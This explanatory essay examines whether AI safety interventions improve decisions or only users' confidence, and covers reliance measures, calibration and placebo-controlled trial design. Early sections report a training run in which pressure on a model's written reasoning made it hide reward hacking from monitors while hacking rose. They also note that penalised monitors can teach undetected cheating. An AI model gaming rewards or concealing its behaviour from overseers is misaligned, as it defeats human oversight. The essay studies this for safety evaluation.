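# Do AI safety interventions change outcomes, or only users' confidence?

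## The question and the terms it needs

An intervention is a step that people who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) take to make it safer. For example, a company may add an explanation or a warning to a chatbot's answers, penalise cheating while it trains a model, or inspect the model's internal workings before release. An intervention can change outcomes, so that people make fewer mistakes or catch more faults, and it can separately change how confident people are that all is well. Evaluations have often measured mainly confidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that researchers often judge explanations by users' trust, confidence and sense of understanding, which do not always predict how good the decisions are.

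Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Sometimes the model finds a way to score highly without solving the task as intended. This is usually called reward hacking, as in Hu, Ward and colleagues' *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of cheating. One concrete case is a Google training run that acted directly on this written reasoning. Google published an analysis of the run in October 2026.

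*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was hacking far less. Yet features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

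The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible, and the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run. It does not show what caused the extra hacking, which may have come from ordinary training.

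### Four possible results

The outcome is whatever the intervention should improve: correct decisions, errors caught, hidden behaviours found. In the Google run the outcome was the amount of cheating, and the vocabulary of cheating was only a stand-in for it. Confidence is how sure a person says they are that an answer, a decision or a system is right. Either can rise without the other, which leaves four possibilities:

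- Both rise. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, people who saw an AI's explanation along with its answer scored 72.5% in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, against 48.5% for people who saw the answer alone, and they gave the explanations high marks for clarity.
- Only the outcome rises. When Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's answers to visual puzzles, accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence on a five-point scale barely moved (3.66 before, 3.61 after).
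- Only confidence rises. The same people then saw an explanation of the AI's answer to each puzzle, and their confidence rose to 3.81 while their accuracy stayed put at 48.8%.
- Neither rises. In a classification task that *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes, people who saw the concepts an AI had detected as well as its label scored 83%, against 81% with the label alone, a difference well within chance, and their confidence did not differ either.

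The LSAT example fits a little loosely, because rating an explanation's clarity is different from being certain of one's own answer. The help was also limited. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations still found the right answer only 47.5% of the time.

The puzzle experiment separates the two effects more clearly because it compares the same people on the same puzzles. Its 27 participants answered each puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing the explanation. But no one answered a third time without seeing an explanation, so some of the late rise in confidence could come from having more time to settle on an answer.

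A nearly unchanged average can also hide help and harm that offset each other. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes people who classified news articles, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and explanation. Their overall agreement with the reference labels rose only from 47% to about 50%. Agreement rose from 68% to 76% where the AI matched the reference labels, but fell from 26% to 18% where the AI fully diverged from them. Confidence rose in both cases, so some people became more confident while agreeing less with the reference labels.

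### Trust, reliance and explanations

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's advice. A questionnaire can't stand in for behaviour, because attitudes can change when behaviour doesn't. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites earlier work by Leffrang and Mueller in which labelling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they took its advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that did find an effect on behaviour. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to follow it in risky decisions, even against their own interest.

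Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong. In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, but overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. A substantial part of the increase was on incorrect predictions, though that result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Since people can rely on an AI more without making better decisions, researchers also measure discrimination, the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

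An explanation is anything that accompanies an output to show why the system gave it. It may be a paragraph of text, a heatmap of the parts of a picture that influenced the result, or a list of detected concepts. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. By the end of Google's training run, more than a third of the model's hacks came with reasoning that was unfaithful in that it left out the hack.

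An explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the way the model reached its answer. A written argument for an LSAT answer can help because the reader can check each step, even if the model reached its answer another way. A perfectly faithful account of the model's arithmetic might help nobody. An explanation may also sway people when it contains no real reason. In a well-known study, a stranger could get to the front of the queue for a copying machine by giving a reason without content.

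An interpretability tool is a method for explaining or predicting a model's behaviour from its internal workings. As the Google case shows, part of the appeal is that such a tool does not depend on what the model writes about itself. But a person still has to interpret the tool's output, and a plausible interpretation can raise confidence just as a plausible paragraph from the model can.

### When belief changes performance

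The word placebo comes from medicine, where a sham treatment can bring patients real benefits. Von Felten and colleagues quote a definition by Shapiro, which in simplified form describes a placebo effect as an effect of a procedure that works through a psychological mechanism and has little or nothing to do with what the procedure specifically does. In AI use, it is a change that comes from believing one has help from AI.

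In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people solving word puzzles that an adaptive AI was supporting them, when none was. This belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and their expectations stayed higher after the task. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though this may be because good puzzle-solvers expect to do well.

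A later experiment shows a change in performance more directly. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked people to identify a letter that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Each person did the task with a sham AI supposedly on and supposedly off, in varying order. With the AI "on", they were right 90.07% of the time, compared with 89.35% with it "off", and they answered in 604 milliseconds rather than 611. Both differences are tiny. The speed difference also did not depend on whether participants said afterwards that they had believed in the system, which fits poorly with the obvious explanation that believing in the AI made them faster. Still, something about the supposed presence of an AI seems to have made people slightly better at the task.

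The effect does not appear in every study. Von Felten and colleagues gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and presented it as AI-assisted in two of three rounds. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, errors, perceived workload and usability ratings did not differ. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the study could easily have missed one as small as that in the letter task.

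So a placebo effect can improve outcomes. If belief in an intervention makes a radiologist look harder, patients benefit. But it would be a mistake to credit that benefit to the intervention's content, and then to expect a better-informed explanation or a more accurate tool to add to it.

### When confidence should fall

Suppose a user is 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time. A warning that lowers that confidence to 60% is useful even if no answer has changed yet, because the user now has a reason to look things up. The warning would count as a failure if it were judged by whether people feel reassured.

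Some interventions aim to do this. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that flags doubtful passages in chatbot conversations, such as likely inventions or flattery. In a trial, 45 frequent chatbot users used it for two weeks, with the flags visible in the second week. One participant wrote afterwards that chatbots may be inaccurate more often than they had thought. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. Doubt is useful only if it changes what users do, and a user who distrusts every answer rejects the correct ones too.

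### Why false reassurance is a safety problem

An intervention that makes people feel protected may lead them to check less, which could make outcomes worse even if the intervention partly works. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone catches 50 of every 100 errors, and a new tool catches 20 of the 100. If the reviewer stays as careful as before, they catch half of the remaining 80, and the total rises to 60. If the tool makes them relax and catch only 30% of the remaining 80, the total falls to 44. In general, let *c* be the share of errors the reviewer catches alone, *t* the share the tool catches, and *r* the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches when using the tool. The tool helps only if *t* + (1 − *t*)*r* is greater than *c*. In this example, the reviewer must catch 37.5% of what the tool misses to break even.

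Only experiments can show whether people really relax in this way, but there are signs that confidence affects whether they reconsider. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, when the AI's answer conflicted with a person's own, each additional point of confidence the person had before seeing it went with about 42% lower odds of switching. This is a correlation, and standing firm is sensible when one is right. People's confidence can also come from an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

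Different people can be falsely reassured about different things, and for an ordinary user it is usually a single answer. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues tested puts a green "No issues detected" label under answers that pass its check. On 100 test conversations, the check agreed with the researchers 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. A second human agreed with them 71% of the time, so the check did respectably on a hard task, but its green label is far from a guarantee that an answer has no problems.

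Professionals' confidence concerns decisions they are responsible for, and expertise does not prevent it from being misplaced. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, the agreement reinforced the mistake. The original researchers called this false confirmation, and surprisingly, time pressure weakened it.

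Auditors examine a model on behalf of others, and developers decide how to train it and whether to release it. Both must judge a whole system, so their mistakes can affect everyone who uses it. An auditor who finds nothing with an interpretability tool may conclude that there was nothing to find. Developers face a similar ambiguity when a monitor's alarms become rarer during training. Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may fail later, because penalising the cheating it detects can teach the model to cheat in ways it misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, and delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even hacks that the monitors could not detect, a result that counting alarms could not have established.

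## Measures that separate better decisions from greater confidence

A count of alarms leaves out the cheating that set off no alarm. A count of how often people follow an AI is incomplete in a similar way, because it leaves out whether the AI was right. When someone accepts or rejects an AI's answer, there are four possible results:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
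| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance mean little on their own, because a user can avoid over-relying by rejecting every AI answer and avoid under-relying by accepting every one. On multiple-choice questions, a user who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one, so Cohen and colleagues count a recovery from an AI error only when the person then picks the right answer.

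### How persuasion can pass for help

Suppose a user has to judge whether an AI's answers are right. Without explanations they accept 60% of the answers, and with explanations they accept 80%. The increase is the same for right and wrong answers. What happens to the user's accuracy depends entirely on the AI:

| Share of AI answers that are right | User's accuracy without explanations | User's accuracy with explanations |
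|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 38% |

In the top row, the user with explanations accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so 68 of the 100 judgments are correct. In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right and acceptance rises by the same amount *d* for right and wrong answers, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*. The user's discrimination is zero throughout the table, since they are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so a 12-point gain in accuracy can come entirely from persuading the user to accept more answers.

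It is still a gain, and it might satisfy someone who always asks a good system the same kind of question. But it becomes a loss on questions the AI usually gets wrong. It also defeats the purpose of having a person check the AI, because the person now lets more of its mistakes through.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised appropriate reliance, the paper's overall score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet their effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Chance could easily account for that drop, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made over-reliance worse. But, as the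 paper warns, the higher overall score isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

In the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. This pattern indicates real help, because persuasion alone would have reduced recovery from wrong answers.

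### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory puts numbers on the difference between these two patterns. It treats a person as an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far apart the evidence for real signals and for noise lies, relative to its spread. The criterion, written *c*, measures where the person puts the threshold, and so captures response bias, a general readiness to say yes or no. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

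*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For AI advice, *H* is the share of right answers the user accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative *c* means they lean towards accepting. In the worked example, *d′* is zero with and without explanations, while *c* falls from −0.25 to −0.84. The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong answers is equally spread out, which may not be true.

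*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they switched in 20%. Applying the formulas to these averages gives a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and strongly reluctant to change their answers. In the four datasets where some people also saw explanations, neither quantity changed in a consistent direction.

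People who are reluctant to take an AI's advice make more mistakes when the AI is much better than they are at the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by taking more of its advice, even without getting better at judging when the advice was right.

An intervention can also improve discrimination itself. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a training session that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Their *d′* rose by 0.36. Seeing so few real images could have made them more likely to answer "AI-generated" regardless of the image, but the shift in *c* towards that answer was small and could have been due to chance.

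Bias can also shift towards suspicion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The models also saw accounts, at varying levels of detail, of how an assistant had supposedly verified its choice. They caught nearly every error regardless of the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, one model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, so it barely distinguished them from the flawed ones. Chen and colleagues interpret the increase as a stricter threshold rather than a loss of ability. The two are hard to separate here, because a stricter threshold would also be expected to raise the share of errors caught, and that share was already near 100%.

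Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% and 47%. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Palod and colleagues, who also report a "false trust" rate (the share of accepted answers that were wrong), conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet *d′*, which measures that ability separately from how readily people accept answers, works out at 0.58 for the reasoning and 0.54 for the two-sided arguments, against 0.19 for people who saw only the answer. On these figures, people who saw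 the reasoning accepted answers more readily, but the two groups were about equally good at telling right from wrong. Each group made fewer than 200 judgments, so even the advantage over seeing the answer alone is uncertain.

### Answers before and after advice

People who accept an AI's answer are not always relying on it, because they may have already reached the same answer themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore does not count such cases as evidence of reliance. Many experiments now ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

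Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design, which about half of the reviewed studies use:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps their answer.

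In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, these come to 34% and 80%. Persuasion raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance, whereas better discrimination can raise both. The switch fraction, a simpler measure, doesn't separate these effects. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

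Schemmer's measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong, so neither measure would include the pathologists whose mistaken estimates an AI confirmed. An experiment that also measures confidence can detect that kind of harm. Asking people for a first answer may also make them more careful than usual, since most chatbot users don't commit to an answer before they ask.

### Why trust ratings and weight of advice fall short

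Trust questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI followed its advice more often (the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation). But people who based their decisions on the underlying evidence tended to score lower. If high trust scores were the goal, this careful behaviour would have counted as a worse result. Whether trust is warranted depends on how often the system is right, which trust questionnaires don't measure.

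Measuring behaviour instead of attitudes doesn't separate better decisions from greater confidence if the measure leaves out whether the AI was right. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI. Some saw explanations that gave ranges of features, such as floor area, for which the AI's prediction would have changed. These people later chose more often to let the AI make the estimate, which Röber and colleagues count as increased trust and as a benefit. It probably was a benefit here, since people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the trust measure would have shown the same improvement if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

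Weight of advice is a common measure for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a user values a house at $300,000, the AI estimates $400,000 and the user settles on $350,000, the weight is 0.5, whatever the house is worth. The advice halved the user's error if the house is worth $400,000, but created a $50,000 error if it is worth $300,000. Researchers can partly fix the measure by calculating it separately for good and bad advice, which restores the two rows of the acceptance table.

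### Calibration and the Brier score

Someone is well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they are 70% sure. The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match what happened. It is the average squared difference between the confidence stated for each answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

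Suppose a person gets 70% of answers right and always says they are 70% sure. Each right answer contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to their Brier score and each wrong one 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. If an explanation makes them 90% sure of every answer without changing any of them, the score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

If a person always states the same confidence *f* and is right a share *p* of the time, their score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The second term penalizes poor calibration and is zero only when *f* equals *p*. People therefore cannot expect to improve their score by stating a confidence other than the one they hold. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) recommends them for experiments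 that ask people what they believe.

Many experiments measure confidence with rating scales instead of probabilities, which limits what they can show. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, for example, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, but we can't tell whether participants ended up overconfident, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a known probability.

Good calibration is also different from knowing which of one's answers are right. Suppose one person is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% right. Another is 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest, and is right 90% and 50% of the time respectively. Both get 70% right overall and are perfectly calibrated, but the second person knows which half to check, and their Brier score is 0.17 instead of 0.21. Someone can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly overconfident.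 If a third person gets 70% right but is 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one, they score 0.27. Because a single Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, a study has to report the three separately to show what an explanation changed.

### What an ideal user could have achieved

*d′* may be low because people missed information that would have let them tell right answers from wrong ones, or because no such information was available. Comparing real people with an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the same information can distinguish these causes.

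*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how well people choose between their own answer and an AI's. Suppose a test is scored out of 100, and always following whichever is more accurate overall, the person or the AI, scores 70. An ideal user, who sees each question and both answers and knows how often each tends to be right in such cases, scores 90. If real people score 75, they gain 5 of the 20 points available from choosing well.

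The next step is to split the missing 15 points by cause. Suppose an ideal user who had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real users did would score 88. Then 2 points are reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other 13 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school entrance questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The 2024 reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from people failing to distinguish when to follow the AI from when not to, so a general warning to trust it less would have gained almost nothing.

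*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) extends the method to explanations. It starts by proving that an ideal user who already has the case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation generated only from those two things, because the user could already work out anything it conveys. The same reasoning limits what an interpretability tool can add. An explanation of this kind can help only because real people don't work out everything they could from the case and the prediction.

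Researchers can check how much useful information an explanation adds before testing it on anyone. They collect people's unaided decisions and estimate how much better an ideal user could do with those decisions plus the explanation than with the decisions alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives a general definition of this added value. If the added value is close to zero, the explanation contains almost nothing useful that people hadn't already taken into account, though it could still draw their attention to something in the case.

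In two older experiments on judging whether product reviews were positive, the added value was near zero for almost every type of explanation. As expected, the explanations changed people's accuracy by only −2 to +1 percentage points. There was more to gain on the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance. Heatmaps that highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Lai and Tan, who ran the original experiment, had found that random heatmaps also made people accept the AI's predictions more often. Because the AI was right 87% of the time, greater acceptance alone could produce such a gain, as in the first worked example.

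### Can the benchmark be trusted?

The ideal user knows every statistical pattern that links the available information to the right answer. Researchers have to estimate those patterns from a limited number of cases. If every case is a unique piece of text, a naive estimate just matches each text to its answer, which makes the ideal user look perfect and overstates real people's losses. The main figures in the 2024 reanalysis rest on an estimate of this kind, which the paper describes as an upper bound. The paper also groups similar cases together to get a more cautious estimate, and reports that this supports the same conclusions.

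The problem is deeper for logic questions, because the answer follows from the text. An ideal reader would need neither the AI nor an explanation. The proof about explanations still holds, but it has little bearing on readers who can't do the reasoning themselves, who are the people explanations are meant for. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges a related limit. Its method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain, but not how much of that a real person could achieve.

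The proof also does not cover explanations that bring in outside facts, such as a source the user hasn't seen. And people may know things the researchers didn't record, as when a doctor has examined the patient but the AI has seen only the scan. To account for this, the 2025 paper uses people's own decisions as evidence of what they knew. If adding those decisions to the recorded information improves the ideal user's score, people must have known something extra. This method can detect extra knowledge only to the extent that people acted on it.

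The comparison also depends on what counts as a good result. If missing a tumour is far worse than ordering a needless biopsy, the best decision in a doubtful case changes, and so does the benchmark. Participants need to know how the researchers will score them, and often they don't. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 had given participants, in at least one version of the experiment, enough information to work out the best choice even in principle. In the other 29, people may have fallen short because they reasoned badly or because they lacked essential information, such as the prevalence of the condition they had to diagnose.

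## Trial designs that separate a real effect from the effect of belief

Accuracy, *d′* and the Brier score measure how well people did, but not why. If people with a new tool do better than people without it, the cause may be the tool's content or a placebo effect. Researchers need a carefully chosen comparison to tell these apart.

### What each comparison isolates

The simplest trial gives the tool to one randomly chosen group and nothing to another. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any systematic difference in their results comes from receiving the tool. But people who receive the tool know they have it, so the difference includes the effect of that knowledge. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, consider this comparison flawed for testing explanations, because they expect almost any explanation that is not obviously false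 to satisfy users more than no explanation.

A placebo-controlled trial gives one group the tool and the other a convincing imitation. Both groups believe they have help, so any difference between their results comes from the tool's content. This comparison can't show how much belief contributes, or whether either group did better than it would have with no tool. Answering those questions requires a third group that receives nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used this design to compare no explanations, placebic explanations and explanations that users could act on.

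The balanced placebo design adds a fourth group: people who receive the real thing but believe they have nothing. It crosses what researchers tell people with what they give them. According to Atlas (2023), in *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*, it was first a tool for studying alcohol. With invented accuracies for an AI tool, the four groups might look like this:

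| | Given no AI help | Given AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Told they have no help** | 60% | 66% |
| **Told they have help** | 64% | 70% |

The tool raises accuracy from 60% to 66% among people who expect no help, a real effect of 6 points. Believing in the tool raises accuracy from 60% to 64% among people who receive no help, a belief effect of 4 points. Someone who ran only the simplest trial would compare 60% with 70% and attribute all 10 points to the tool. A placebo-controlled trial would compare 64% with 70% and correctly measure the tool's effect as 6 points.

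The placebo-controlled trial gives the right answer because the two effects add together. Suppose the last group had scored 67% instead, perhaps because people who believe in the tool work harder and already catch some of the mistakes it would have caught. The trial would then show an effect of only 3 points, though the tool raises scores by 6 points among people who don't expect it.

In *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 180 adults to caffeine or placebo capsules. Each person took the capsules on two days, once from a bottle labelled "caffeine" and once from a bottle labelled "placebo". On a measure that summed people's ratings of their own energy over four hours, caffeine alone added 20.8 units, belief alone added 16.6, and the two together added 29.5. That is less than the 37.4 units the separate effects add up to, but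 the difference could be due to chance. Caffeine also clearly raised blood pressure, while belief had no detectable effect on it. If the trial had measured only how people felt, belief would have looked nearly as powerful as the drug.

Studies of other drugs give mixed results on whether the effect of a drug and the effect of expecting it add together. Atlas reports that they did for pain with the painkiller remifentanil, but that in a study of the anaesthetic lidocaine, expectations had an effect only when people received the drug. So researchers can't assume that the effects of an AI tool and of believing in it will add together.

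The design also raises an ethical problem because, as Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) point out in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, it deceives participants in two of its four groups. Hammami and colleagues explained the deception afterwards and asked for consent again, and all 95 people they could reach gave it. In a working clinic, the deception could also affect patients if doctors become less careful because they believe a sham AI tool is really checking their work.

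### Why blinding is hard with AI

A trial is blind if participants don't know which version they have. Blinding can work when the AI only marks places on an image. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), doctors used either a system that signals possible growths in the bowel or a sham, and neither doctors nor patients knew which was running. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* describes a similar trial for scans of the brain's arteries, and reports only two earlier blinded randomised trials of AI in its own and related fields.

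A chatbot is much harder to imitate, because anyone can test it with an easy question. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), experienced researchers said that blinding participants is often infeasible, and that blinding the people who assess the results only partly solves the problem. For example, in the colonoscopy trial *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, the doctors knew when the AI was on, but the pathologist who examined the tissue did not. This kept the pathologist from favouring the AI, but it couldn't stop the doctors from searching more or less carefully when they knew they had help.

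The hardest group to create is the one that receives help without knowing it. Researchers can hide some kinds of help, such as a correction to the path of a mouse cursor, but they can't hide an explanation. They could describe it as meaningless filler, but then people might not take it seriously enough to read it, and it wouldn't help them. Caffeine doesn't have this problem because it works whether or not people believe in it. For explanations, a placebo-controlled trial is usually more practical.

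Whether researchers should remove the effect of belief depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. An organisation that wants to know what will happen when it introduces the tool in the invented example may care about all 10 points, provided its staff believe in the tool as much as the participants did and keep believing in it. A developer who wants to know whether the tool's content works needs the 6 points that remain after the effect of belief is removed.

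### Measuring expectations

Researchers who can't control what participants believe can measure it instead. Before each round of their sham-AI mouse experiment, von Felten and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they expected to do compared with the other set-ups. The average was 3.6 for the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 for each supposed AI version. At the end they asked participants about deception, and no one had suspected any. Without these checks, they couldn't have known whether belief had failed to improve performance or participants had never believed the story.

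If researchers measure people's beliefs only after the task, those beliefs could be a result of good performance rather than a cause, because someone who has just done well may conclude that they must have had help. But asking people early on to compare the set-ups may suggest to them that the set-ups ought to differ.

Researchers also can't rely on a modest description to keep expectations down. Kloft and colleagues told some participants to expect poor performance from their sham AI, and those participants still did slightly better with it.

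### Matching a placebo for length and style

If a real explanation is longer or better written than the placebo, a difference in results could come from the writing. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). They had language models explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then made placebos by shuffling the explanations so that each forecast was paired with an explanation written for a different forecast. The real and placebo explanations were the same set of texts, so they matched in length and style.

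But a shuffled explanation can still affect users. It gives wrong details about the forecast, which could mislead readers or make them realize the explanation is fake. It may also contain true general information, such as which factors usually drive the forecasts. If real explanations do no better than shuffled ones, their details about the particular case probably add little, but the general information in both might still be useful. A placebo that only repeats what the user can already see avoids these problems, but is harder to pass off as a real explanation.

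### Why the AI must sometimes be wrong

A test also needs cases in which the AI is wrong, because when the AI is right, persuading users looks the same as helping them. Lukassen and colleagues show how misleading a test without such cases can be, although they used two language models in place of human users. The models judged whether forecasts were reliable. On ordinary forecasts, explanations raised the share of correct judgments from 95.0% to 98.3%. Lukassen and colleagues then corrupted the data behind the forecasts, so that the correct judgment was "unreliable". The models gave that judgment 30% of the time without explanations and 15% of the time with them.

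The models could tell good forecasts from bad about equally well with and without explanations (calculated *d′* was about 1.1 in both cases), but explanations made them more willing to call any forecast reliable (calculated *c* fell from −1.1 to −1.6). In a test with only ordinary forecasts, this would have looked like a small improvement.

Good AI systems make few mistakes, so researchers often show participants more errors than users would normally see. Otherwise, 100 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time would give only about five chances to observe over-reliance. But participants who notice many errors may become more suspicious, so the results may not apply to a system that rarely fails.

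### Why small studies find confidence effects and miss accuracy effects

Suppose an explanation really does raise accuracy from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual two-sided 5% test, researchers need this many independent judgments in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.60 and *p*₂ is 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 1,470.

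Now suppose the explanation also raises confidence by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary. Detecting that effect takes *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5², or about 63 people per group. The accuracy effect is only about a tenth of a standard deviation in single right-or-wrong answers. Because it is one fifth as large as the confidence effect, detecting it takes about 25 times as many observations.

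If 63 people per group answer one question each, the study will probably detect the rise in confidence but has only about a 9% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy. The researchers would then report that the explanation increased confidence without improving decisions, even though it improved decisions too.

A trial needs fewer people if each person answers more questions. With 20 questions each, 74 people per group are enough if the answers are independent. They usually aren't, because some people are better at the task than others. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers raises the requirement to about 143 people per group. Having the same people work both with and without the tool can lower it again, because each person's results are then compared with their own.

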